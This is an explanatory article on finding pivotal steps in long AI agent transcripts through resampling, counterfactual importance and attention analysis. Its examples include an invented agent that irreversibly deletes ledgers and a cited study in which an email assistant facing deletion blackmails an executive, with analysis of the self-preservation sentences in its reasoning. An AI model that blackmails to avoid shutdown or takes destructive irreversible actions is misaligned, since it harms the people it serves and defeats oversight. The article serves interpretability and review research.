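# Triage of Long AI Agent Transcripts by Locating Pivotal Decision Steps

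## What is being triaged, and what makes a step pivotal?

Transcript triage means picking out the few parts of an AI agent's long transcript that a reviewer should read closely. An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and repeats until it finishes or runs out of time. The transcript is the full record of that loop. Developers read transcripts to learn why an agent failed. Safety evaluators also read them to check whether an agent cheated or did something unauthorised.

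An agent that works for hours can produce more text than anyone has time to read carefully. One proposed remedy is to find the steps that most shaped what followed and focus the review on them. Whether that is a good idea depends a lot on what "most shaped what followed" means, and the phrase has at least four reasonable readings.

### What a transcript contains

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) identifies four kinds of information in each step of a transcript: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes, and the observation it gets back. A step here means one action together with its result. In research on reasoning traces, the text a model writes while thinking and before it answers or acts, a step is a single sentence.

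In the invented run below, someone asks an agent to free up space on an office file server by deleting duplicate files while keeping one copy of each file. The run succeeds if, at the end, the space is free and every file's contents still exist somewhere.

| Step | What the agent writes and does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the folders on the server | Folder names; drive size 4 terabytes |
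| 2 | Notes that the drive holds 2 terabytes; checks free space | 3% free |
| 3 | Searches for files that share a name and a size | 1,900 pairs |
| 4 | Opens two pairs, finds each identical, and concludes that a matching name and size is proof enough | The contents of four files |
| 5 | Writes a script to delete one file from every pair | Script saved |
| 6 | Runs the script in trial mode and skims the output | A list of 1,900 files, including ledgers from different years |
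| 7 | Runs the script for real | 1,900 files now in the recycle bin |
| 8 | Empties the bin to release the space | Bin empty |
| 9 | Checks free space again | 31% free |
| 10 | Runs a routine health check before reporting | The accounting program cannot find last year's ledger |

Real transcripts have the same structure but are much longer. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The average run had 73.1 messages and about 65,100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About 49,100 of those tokens came from tools, and only 15,300 from the agent's own reasoning. Across the eight models, the average ranged from 24,000 to 118,300 tokens per run.

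Transcripts of other kinds of work are longer. Huo and colleagues say a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Transluce, a research lab that built the review tool Docent, says a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands. By the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens, 300,000 tokens is about 225,000 words. Reading that many takes fifteen hours at 250 words a minute, and command output is slower to read than prose.

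The tasks are also getting longer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

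METR explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent spends on it. Its hours therefore do not convert directly into pages of transcript. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Still, a task that would take a skilled person two working days involves many more decisions than a one-hour task, and someone has to check them however quickly the agent made them.

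Having another language model read the transcripts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that shortens each transcript to a fixed number of characters before a model judges it, because the full text may be too long to send.

### Triage, review budget and recall

A reviewer first has to choose which transcripts to open. A METR time-horizon evaluation, for example, produces about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag the ones that may involve cheating, and several people then check the flagged runs. Step triage comes after that, when the reviewer has opened a transcript and must decide which of its steps to read closely. Resampling, replay and the other techniques for finding pivotal steps help only with this second choice.

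A selection of steps can be judged by its review budget and its recall. The review budget is the share of steps the reviewer reads closely. Recall is the share of the steps worth flagging that are among those read. Suppose a careful reader of the file-server run would flag steps 2, 4, 6 and 8. A reviewer who reads only steps 4, 8 and 9 has a review budget of 30% and a recall of 50%. Reading steps at random would give a recall equal to the budget on average, so a triage method is useful only if its recall is higher than its budget.

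*EviSearch* (2026) describes triage in a different kind of review. Its system extracts data from clinical trials into tables and queues doubtful cells for a person to check. The queue held 15.6% of the cells and 40% of the errors. Checking it raised the table's accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, while checking the same number of cells at random would have raised it to 93.00%. The queue was therefore well worth having, but it missed 60% of the errors.

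A ranking can also do worse than chance on the errors that are hardest to spot. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares methods for choosing which of a model's answers to financial questions a person should review. When 20% of the answers could be reviewed, methods that relied on the model's visible output caught 7% to 25% of the confident wrong answers, while random selection would catch about 20%. Methods that used the model's internal states caught 26% to 40%.

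Steps in a transcript are harder to triage than table cells or separate answers. A reviewer can mostly check one cell or answer without looking at the others, but whether a step was sensible often depends on what the agent had already seen.

### Why the run could have gone differently

At each point in a text, a language model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the software draws from them at random, so the same text can continue in different ways. The policy is the model's probabilities over what it does next, given everything so far. The prefix of a step is everything in the transcript before it. A rollout is one continuation sampled from the model, from a prefix to the end.

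Suppose the agent is run 100 times from the prefix of step 4, which consists of the task and steps 1 to 3. In 80 rollouts it compares the files' contents before deleting anything, and 74 of those succeed. In the other 20 it relies on names and sizes, as it did in the reviewer's transcript in the table, and only 6 succeed, when the agent spots the ledgers in the trial output or restores them from the bin. The agent's chance of success was therefore 80% before step 4 (74 + 6 of 100) and 30% after it (6 of 20).

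Bogdan and Macar, who developed a resampling method for finding the most influential sentences in reasoning traces, make the same point about these traces. Fixing the text up to a given sentence leaves a distribution of possible continuations, and the original trace contains only one sample from it.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran one coding agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28. On the other 45 tasks, or 30%, the same agent with the same instructions sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so the result depended on chance. On the 28 tasks where it always failed, the agent had little or no chance of success to lose, so there is no good answer in these terms to which step lost the run.

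### Four meanings of "pivotal"

Suppose the chance of success in the file-server run stays at 80% through step 3, then falls to 30% at step 4, 20% at step 6 and zero at step 8.

The step that most changed the outcome is step 4. Shen and colleagues give this idea an exact form. They write hₜ for the history after step t, and V(hₜ) for the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes from that history with whatever budget of steps remains. The drop at step t is

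Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ),

and they call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. On a failed run the drops add up to the chance of success at the start. In the invented run they are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.20, which sum to 0.80, so step 4 carries five eighths of the loss. Nothing about it looks alarming on the page. The agent opened some files and drew a conclusion.

The earliest error is at step 2, where the agent recorded the drive's size as half its true value. The agent never used that number again, and the error did not change the chance of success. A reviewer told to find the first mistake would correctly stop at step 2 without learning why the ledgers vanished.

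Failure attribution benchmarks test whether a model can name the step at fault. They often try to exclude slips of this kind by looking for a decisive error step, which is the earliest step whose error caused the task to fail. Liang and colleagues, for instance, ask for the earliest decision that establishes the failure, such that correcting it would make a right answer possible again. In the file-server run, that is again step 4.

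The decisive error step may not be the step with the largest drop, though, because V measures each action against what the agent usually does. If an agent trusted names and sizes in 99 of 100 rollouts, its chance of success would already be low before step 4 and would hardly fall there, but a reader would still be right to identify step 4 as the error that made the run fail.

Step 8 settled the outcome. Until then, the ledgers were in the recycle bin and the agent could still have restored them. Shen and colleagues call this the point of no return, the earliest step from which they can be statistically confident that the agent's chance of success stays at or below 15%. Someone able to interrupt the agent while it works would care most about this step, since the last useful moment to intervene is just before it.

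The harm becomes visible only at step 10, when the accounting program fails to find its file. For coding agents, Shen and colleagues define the first symptom as the first explicit failure signal, such as a failing test or an error message, after the agent has begun editing code. Seven of the 47 failed runs they studied had no such signal. If the file-server agent had skipped its health check, its transcript would have ended with 31% free space and no sign of a problem.

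The four meanings can point to different steps in real runs, not just in invented ones designed to separate them. In those 47 failures, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In 35 of them, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit, while the agent was still mostly reading. In the search agents that Liang and colleagues studied, by contrast, 45.9% of the critical errors fell in the final third of the run. The two studies differ in the kind of task, the definition, and the method (reruns for the coding agents, expert reading for the search agents), so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results. Together, though, they give little support for a general rule such as "read the opening closely".

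A failure may also have no single pivotal step. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff when the largest drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. The file-server run is a cliff. Of the 47 real failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion.

### The case for triage and the case for reading everything

One reason for triage is that reviewers have limited time, and most of a long transcript is tool output with no bearing on what went wrong. Reading everything is also imperfect. Bogdan and Macar warn that an intuitive reading of a reasoning trace will often miss the most influential sentences. The experts who labelled search-agent failures for Liang and colleagues used a form of triage themselves. A language model proposed likely regions of each transcript, and the experts confirmed, corrected or discarded them.

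The argument for full review is that scoring steps by their effect on an outcome finds only the steps that affected that outcome. Suppose that at step 3 the agent had also opened the payroll folder, which it had no reason to read. This would not have changed the chance of freeing up disk space without losing a file, so a method based on task success would rank the step near the bottom. A selected step can also mislead when read alone. Step 4 looks like a sensible spot check to anyone who has not seen from step 3 that there were 1,900 pairs to check.

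## How does resampling measure how much one reasoning step matters?

Rerunning the agent from step 4 of the file-server run would show that the step cut the agent's chance of success from 80% to 30%, which a close reading would not reveal. The methods for turning such reruns into a score come mostly from work on reasoning traces, where the model only writes text and there is no file server to restore.

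### Forcing an early answer

In an older method, the experimenter cuts the trace off after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used it to test whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 reasoning traces per question. They then counted how often the model gave the same answer after a partial trace as after the full one. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

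Researchers still use forced answers to find out when a model has settled on an answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) forces an answer at every step boundary and looks for the first step where the model answers correctly. It treats everything the model writes after that as performance.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the method to score individual sentences, and called the score forced-answer importance. They stopped the model after each sentence, added the opening words of a final answer, and sampled 100 completions. A sentence's score is the difference between the answers sampled just before it and just after it. Sentences that carry out calculations scored highest.

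An early plan may not improve the model's answer until much later. Suppose the model picks a method that will work in sentence 3 and finishes calculating the answer in sentence 40. If the experimenter interrupts after sentence 3, the model has a plan but no result, so it guesses, much as it would have after sentence 2. Sentence 3 then scores close to zero and sentence 40 scores high, even though sentence 40 was almost certain to follow once the model had chosen its method. The traces that Lanham and colleagues studied averaged four sentences, which left little room for this kind of error, but modern reasoning traces run to hundreds of sentences.

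### Counterfactual importance in three stages

The remedy is to let the model finish. Bogdan and colleagues define the counterfactual importance of a sentence Sᵢ in three stages.

The first stage is sampling. The model runs 100 times from the prefix of Sᵢ, each time writing a replacement sentence Tᵢ and continuing to an answer. It also runs 100 times from just after Sᵢ, keeping the original sentence. The rollouts that keep Sᵢ also replace the sentence after it, so the whole trace needs only about 100 rollouts per sentence.

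Next they compare the two sets of answers using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the possible answers a,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)).

Here P is the distribution with the sentence replaced, and Q is the distribution with it kept. The result is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

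The file-server run can supply some numbers. Of 100 rollouts from the prefix of step 4, 80 succeed and 20 fail. Suppose that another 100 rollouts with the original step 4 kept give 30 successes and 70 failures. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) = 0.785 − 0.251 ≈ 0.53.

Bogdan and colleagues call this first version resampling importance. One flaw is that a rollout meant to leave out a step can end up repeating it. In the example, the agent relied on names and sizes again in 20 of the 100 rollouts that were supposed to do without step 4. Those rollouts don't show what happens when the agent does something else, and including them makes the two distributions more similar.

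The third stage therefore keeps only the rollouts whose replacement has a different meaning. In the example that leaves the 80 rollouts in which the agent compared the files' contents, of which 74 succeeded, or 92.5%. The divergence becomes

0.925 × ln(0.925 / 0.3) + 0.075 × ln(0.075 / 0.7) = 1.042 − 0.168 ≈ 0.87.

Written out in full, with A for the answer when Sᵢ stays, A′ for the answer when the model writes something else, and ≉ for "differs in meaning from", the definition is

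importance(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ).

Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model to decide whether two sentences count as different. The model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below 0.8, which was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different. This cut-off is a convention, and sentences can get a high similarity score even when they differ only by a number or the word "not", which may be the difference that matters in a maths problem.

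The filter also works badly for steps the model nearly always takes. If 97 of 100 replacements repeat the original idea, the distribution without it is estimated from only three rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unstable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original. This method therefore also struggles with the agent that trusts names and sizes 99 times out of 100.

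### Did the step help or hurt?

KL divergence doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt. The 0.87 for step 4 shows that the step changed the outcome a great deal, but a reviewer would have to look at the success rates to learn that the change was for the worse. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. Suppose that half the rollouts give the right answer with or without a particular sentence, but the sentence changes the shares of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% of all rollouts to 10% and 40%. The divergence is 0.42, even though the chance of being right hasn't changed.

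Du and colleagues propose a simpler quantity from reinforcement learning, called the advantage. It is the chance of a chosen outcome after the step minus the chance before it. For step 4, it is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. When the chosen outcome is success, the advantage is the negative of the drop that Shen and colleagues use for coding agents.

Resampling can reveal that two sentences that read almost alike have very different effects. In one example, a model twice stopped during a long solution to a geometry problem to suggest that it had made an error. The first suggestion, about the problem setup, had no effect on the chance of reaching the trace's final answer. The second, about the coordinates of one point, led the model to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

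A logically necessary step can have zero advantage. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from any point in the trace. The step that works out part of the expression has zero advantage because the model would have worked out that part anyway. They regard this as correct behaviour, since the step added nothing to what one could already predict. Whether a reviewer should agree depends on the purpose of the review. The advantage is the right measure for finding where the run's chance of success changed. If the reviewer wants to know what the result depends on, counterfactual importance is closer to what they need because it concerns what would happen if the step were different, though this only works if the model sometimes does something different at that step.

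All of these scores require choosing an outcome beforehand. Du and colleagues mostly use whether the rollout reaches the same answer as the original trace, regardless of whether that answer is correct, which suits a reviewer trying to explain what happened. They also run a version that uses correctness as the outcome. In other work, the outcome is whether the model commits blackmail. None of these outcomes would pick out the needless look into the payroll folder.

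### The base-16 problem

Bogdan and colleagues tested their method on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions, and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each of the ten, giving 20 traces that averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They analysed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on the answer.

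Choosing problems of medium difficulty makes sense because resampling can only detect a step's influence if the runs sometimes end differently. The results therefore describe how a model behaves on problems it solves only some of the time.

One of the correct traces answers this question: when the base-16 number 66666 is written in base 2, how many digits does it have? The correct answer is 19. It is easy to answer 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 becomes 0110, and a zero at the front of a number does not count.

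The model starts with the wrong approach. By sentence 8 (counting from zero), it has multiplied five digits by four to get 20, and in sentences 9 to 11 it reaffirms that answer. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12. In sentence 13, the model suggests calculating the number's decimal value and finding how many binary digits that value needs. That share then jumps, and sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

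The next steps are mostly arithmetic. The model converts the number to 419,430 in decimal, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and in sentence 41 it gets 19 digits. It flags the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the calculation, and in sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros do not count. Someone skimming the trace for the insight would probably choose sentence 41, where the right answer first appears, or sentence 66, which explains it, but the model had already changed course before both.

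Bogdan and colleagues point out that forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 doesn't show how important that sentence is. By then the model has proposed a calculation but hasn't started it, and the only answer it has worked out is 20.

In other rollouts, the model wrote different sentences in place of sentence 13. Of the five listed, two led to the right answer. One of these proposed converting to decimal, which is the same idea as sentence 13 in other words, so the filter should remove it. The other proposed converting the number step by step. One of the three that failed began by noting that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary. This showed the leading zero, but the rollout still ended with the wrong answer.

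A high score shows that a sentence mattered to the course of this trace, but not that the model needed the trace to reach the same result. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes cutting a trace and sampling continuations as the standard counterfactual tool for this kind of work. It tested whether any point in a trace offered an advantage that a fresh attempt with the same total budget could not match, and found such points in 1 of 178 experimental cells. This matters less to a reviewer, who has one particular run to explain, than to someone trying to improve the model.

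### The effect of one sentence on a later one

The same rollouts can also show how sentences depend on each other. Instead of comparing final answers, Bogdan and colleagues check whether a particular later sentence still turns up:

importance(Sᵢ → S_later) = P(S_later appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(S_later appears | Sᵢ replaced by something different).

The exact wording will rarely recur, so the sentence in each rollout that is closest in meaning to S_later counts as a match if the similarity is at least 0.8. A positive result means that Sᵢ makes S_later more likely, and a negative result means that Sᵢ makes S_later less likely.

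A trace on a different problem, which the model got wrong, illustrates this. The problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. Sentence 12, a plan to count the 4s in the units place, raised by 39 percentage points the chance of sentence 16, in which the model starts counting the 4s. Sentence 63, which gives the difference as 89, raised by 24 points the chance that the model would next remark on how large the difference was.

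In sentence 39 of the trace, the model adds up the 4s and gets 187 instead of 188, because it had counted 48 in the units place when there are 49. Stating this total reduced the chance that the model would later go back and check the 4s in the hundreds place by 22 percentage points. That check would not have found the mistake, which was in the units place. Still, a sentence that makes later checking less likely is worth a reviewer's attention, and a score based only on the final answer might not reveal it.

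### Ideas that come back after deletion

After a sentence is replaced, its idea can still appear later in the trace. A model that doesn't propose the decimal conversion at sentence 13 may propose it at sentence 15, after it expresses brief doubt about the 20. Reasoning models often revisit their work, so an idea that follows naturally from the problem has many chances to return. When it does, the outcome hardly changes, and the sentence looks unimportant even though its idea may have been essential.

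Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by deleting the idea again each time it returns. The number of rounds this takes is what they call the sentence's resilience. The procedure is:

1. Resample from the sentence's position to the end.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If it is close enough to count as the same idea, add one to the score and resample from there.
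4. Stop when the idea no longer appears, or after a set number of rounds.

They then compute a stricter version of counterfactual importance, called counterfactual++, using only rollouts in which the idea never returned:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ).

This formula differs from the earlier one only in the condition "for every j ≥ i", which requires the replacement and every sentence after it to differ from the deleted sentence.

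Macar and colleagues tried resampling on a scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed in 2025. An AI email assistant learns from a company's messages that the firm will wipe it at five o'clock, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, ran 100 rollouts per sentence, and had another language model sort the results into six types of response, from acceptance to explicit threats.

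In all four models, sentences declaring that the model's survival comes first had the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, though a reader could easily take them for the motive. For a yes-or-no outcome, moving a probability from 50% to 53% gives a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences that formed the plan stood out on this stricter measure, whereas the simpler one had given all kinds of sentence roughly equal scores.

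Planning sentences score high partly because of how the rollouts were selected. Keeping only the rollouts in which an idea never returned means selecting them by what the model wrote later, which is closely tied to what it did. A rollout that never again mentions threatening the executive is almost by definition one without blackmail. This problem affects the finding on self-preservation less, because such selection would more likely exaggerate a difference than hide one. Macar and colleagues present that finding as a null result and do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a part in the model's internal processing, which their method cannot examine.

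### Handwritten and sampled replacements

Skipping the sampling and writing a different sentence into the trace would take much less compute. Lanham and colleagues did something similar in a second experiment. They had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, then put that version into the trace and let the original model continue from there.

Macar and colleagues tested whether such edits give the same results as replacements that the model produces itself. They inserted sentences into traces heading for blackmail and into others heading for whistleblowing. Each sentence expressed doubt, ethical concern, a pause, a question, a possible consequence or an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from a different model's traces or from the same model in a different context. They obtained the rest by sampling the model at the point of insertion and keeping replies with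 the intended meaning. They call only this last group on-policy, meaning text that the model could plausibly have written there.

The sampled sentences had much larger effects on the model's final action. For some targets, they cut the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by as much as 100%, while the other three kinds mostly left it about the same. In conference slides on the same work, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) explain that text from outside triggers the model's error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites the inserted sentence as if it were irrelevant or someone else's.

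They also classified the model's immediate reaction from the 128 characters on either side of the inserted sentence, and repeated this part of the test on MATH problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence and continued as before.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan shift |
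|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail traces, all four kinds of sentence shifted the plan about equally often at first. The large gap in final behaviour must therefore have developed later, which fits the explanation that the model gradually corrects text it did not write. A reviewer who edits a step by hand and reads only the next few lines could therefore easily misjudge the edit's effect.

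In maths, by contrast, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and sampled ones most often, although the sampled ones had the highest average effect on a separate five-point scale (3.84 against 3.49 for handwritten). Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. The case against handwritten edits is therefore strong for decisions like the one in the blackmail scenario but weak for maths. Much of an agent's work, such as debugging a script, falls between these two kinds of task.

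### What it costs

Suppose a trace has N steps of L tokens each, and K rollouts start at every step. A rollout from near the beginning has to write almost the whole trace again, and one from near the end hardly any of it. On average a rollout writes half the trace, or N/2 steps. The total is therefore about

K × N × (N/2) × L = K × L × N² / 2 tokens.

For the average trace in *Thought Anchors*, K is 100, N is 144 and L is about 29, which gives roughly 30 million tokens, or about 7,200 times the length of the trace. All 20 traces would take about 600 million tokens. The estimate assumes that rollouts are about as long as the original, and it excludes the computation needed to read the prefix for each rollout, which caching can reduce.

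Since N appears squared, a trace with twice as many steps of the same size takes four times as much compute. Du and colleagues had this problem even with 50 rollouts per step and a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. In thinking mode, the model wrote traces of hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than 1,000. The team excluded traces with more than 600 steps, which removed 19% of the responses.

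Agent transcripts have fewer steps than their length suggests, because one step is a whole action with its result. The failed search runs that Liang and colleagues collected averaged 73 messages, or about 36 actions with results, and 65,100 tokens. At 100 rollouts per step, scoring one run would take about 117 million tokens. The agent would write only about 28 million of those, and most of the rest would be tool output. That is close to the token count for the maths trace, but scoring an agent run also means carrying out all the searches again.

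Scoring every step is much more expensive for longer runs. A transcript of 300,000 tokens, divided into 500 steps of 600 tokens, would need 50,000 rollouts totaling 7.5 billion tokens. If the agent wrote a quarter of them, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens written, those tokens would cost nearly $19,000. A person could read the same transcript in about fifteen hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $1,500. At these prices, scoring every step of a long transcript isn't worth it just to save a person from reading it. If the original run took eight hours, the rollouts would also average four hours each, or 200,000 hours of agent time in all, though many could run side by side.

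The obvious way to cut the cost of resampling is to score fewer points. Merging every ten steps into one leaves a tenth as many starting points and divides the cost by ten. A reviewer could also score 20 evenly spaced checkpoints in the 500-step transcript, find the stretch where the chance of success changed most, and then score the 25 steps inside it. That requires about 45 starting points instead of 500. This method would miss a stretch in which the agent made a serious mistake and then recovered, because the chance of success would be about the same at both ends. Running fewer rollouts per step also saves money, but it makes the scores noisier.

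Macar and colleagues reduced the amount of resampling in another way when they studied how a model judges job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences from different traces to estimate the effect of each group. This works well for learning how a model tends to reason about one kind of case, but it is little help to a reviewer who needs to know about the steps in a single transcript.

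They say the main limitation of resampling is how much computation it requires, and they consider it better suited for now to analysis after the fact than to monitoring a model while it works. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also describes the method as computationally intensive.

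## What can attention inside the model show about important steps?

Running the model over the existing trace again takes less compute than resampling, and the model's internals can show which earlier sentences its predictions draw on.

Language models use earlier text through a mechanism called attention. To predict the next token, the model gives a weight to every token so far, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. An attention head is a component that computes one such set of weights. Different heads attend to different things, such as the previous word or an earlier mention of the same name. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model in the base-16 example, has 48 layers of 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in total.

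### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

Bogdan and colleagues suspected that important sentences receive unusually heavy attention from later ones, and that only some heads supply it. They looked for those heads as follows:

1. For each head, average the token-to-token weights within every pair of sentences. This gives a table with one row and one column per sentence.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it gets from later sentences at least four sentences away. Neighbouring sentences attend to each other heavily whatever they contain, so this step leaves them out.
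3. Calculate the kurtosis of each head's scores. Kurtosis is a number that rises when a few values lie far from the rest.
4. Take the heads with the highest kurtosis, and average their scores for each sentence.

If one head gives ten sentences the scores 1 through 10, the kurtosis of those scores is about 1.8. If another head gives nine sentences a score of 1 and the tenth a score of 11, the kurtosis is about 8.1. Heads like the second are called receiver heads, and the sentences they single out are called broadcasting sentences.

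Receiver heads are fairly consistent across problems. Heads' kurtosis scores on half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs. However, the correlation between randomly chosen heads was already 0.45, so most of that agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

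To test whether the model needs its receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues switched some of them off and ran the model 16 times on each of 32 maths problems. With every head working, it got 64.1% right. Switching off 128 receiver heads made no significant difference. Switching off 256 cut accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 52.7% for 256 other heads from the same layers, a difference too small to distinguish the two groups. A clear gap appeared only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the total, when accuracy fell to 27.7% without the receiver heads and 37.3% without the others. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the experiment doesn't show that the sentences they attend to matter more than other sentences.

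JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz found receiver heads outside mathematics in a small replication, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*. They spent five days applying the same methods to invented criminal cases. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the receiver heads were mainly in layers 19 to 31, towards the end of the model. Bogdan and colleagues had found receiver heads in the same model on maths problems, but those were not concentrated in later layers.

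### Hiding one sentence from the rest of the trace

Heavy attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the model's predictions would change without it. Attention suppression tests this directly:

1. Run the model over the finished trace and record its predicted probabilities for every token.
2. Run it over the same text again, but stop all later tokens from attending to sentence Sᵢ, in every layer and every head.
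3. At each later token, calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Average the logarithm of these divergences over the tokens of each later sentence Sⱼ. The result is the effect of Sᵢ on Sⱼ.
5. Repeat for every sentence.

Suppression is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling measures total effects. In the base-16 trace, if the model writes something else at sentence 13, it may never convert the number to decimal or reach the answer of 19 in sentence 41. Resampling counts all these changes as the influence of sentence 13. Under suppression, the whole conversion stays in the trace and the model can still read its results in sentences 33 to 39, so hiding sentence 13 should barely affect its prediction of sentence 41.

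A reviewer who wants to find the step that changed the course of a run therefore needs the total effect. The direct effect is more useful for finding which earlier statement a later one relied on.

Suppression also takes much less compute than resampling. Hiding a sentence requires one pass over the rest of the trace, which is about as long as one rollout from that point. With 100 rollouts per sentence, resampling processes roughly 100 times as many tokens, and generating tokens is slower than reading them. For an agent, resampling also requires running the searches or commands again.

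### Links in the base-16 trace

The two methods give complementary pictures of the base-16 trace. Receiver heads concentrate on sentences that start a calculation or state a key result, and these divide the trace into blocks: setting up the decimal conversion, calculating it, finding the number of binary digits, noticing the conflict with 20, and checking the work. Suppression shows connections between the blocks. Bogdan and colleagues highlight five strong links:

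| Link | Earlier sentence | Later sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 → 43 | Decides to check the answer of 20, perhaps for a leading zero | Notes that the answer is now 19 |
| 43 → 65 | Notes that the answer is now 19 | Asks why the two answers differ |
| 12 → 66 | Decides to check the answer of 20, perhaps for a leading zero | Suggests that leading zeros do not count |
| 32 → 46 | Finishes the sum, 419,430 | Decides to check the calculations |
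| 32 → 59 | Finishes the sum, 419,430 | Says the result seems correct |

The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 could help a reviewer see that the model had already raised leading zeros in sentence 12 and then dropped the idea, because sentence 66 reads like a late discovery on its own. None of the five links includes sentence 13, which has the largest effect on the answer according to resampling.

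Shared wording could explain part of the link between sentences 12 and 66, since both mention leading zeros. JeaniceK and colleagues found the same problem in a drug case. The third sentence of the trace appeared to influence the nineteenth, but both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". Some attention heads help the model repeat earlier phrases, so hiding the first occurrence of a phrase makes the second harder to predict even if no reasoning connects them.

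### How far the measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues used rank correlation to compare the measures across their 20 maths traces. A correlation of 1 means two measures put the sentences in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
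| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The agreement is weak but consistent. Receiver-head attention correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 traces, and suppression did in 19. Bogdan and colleagues consider correlations of this size substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is itself noisy, which is a fair defence of the methods as research tools.

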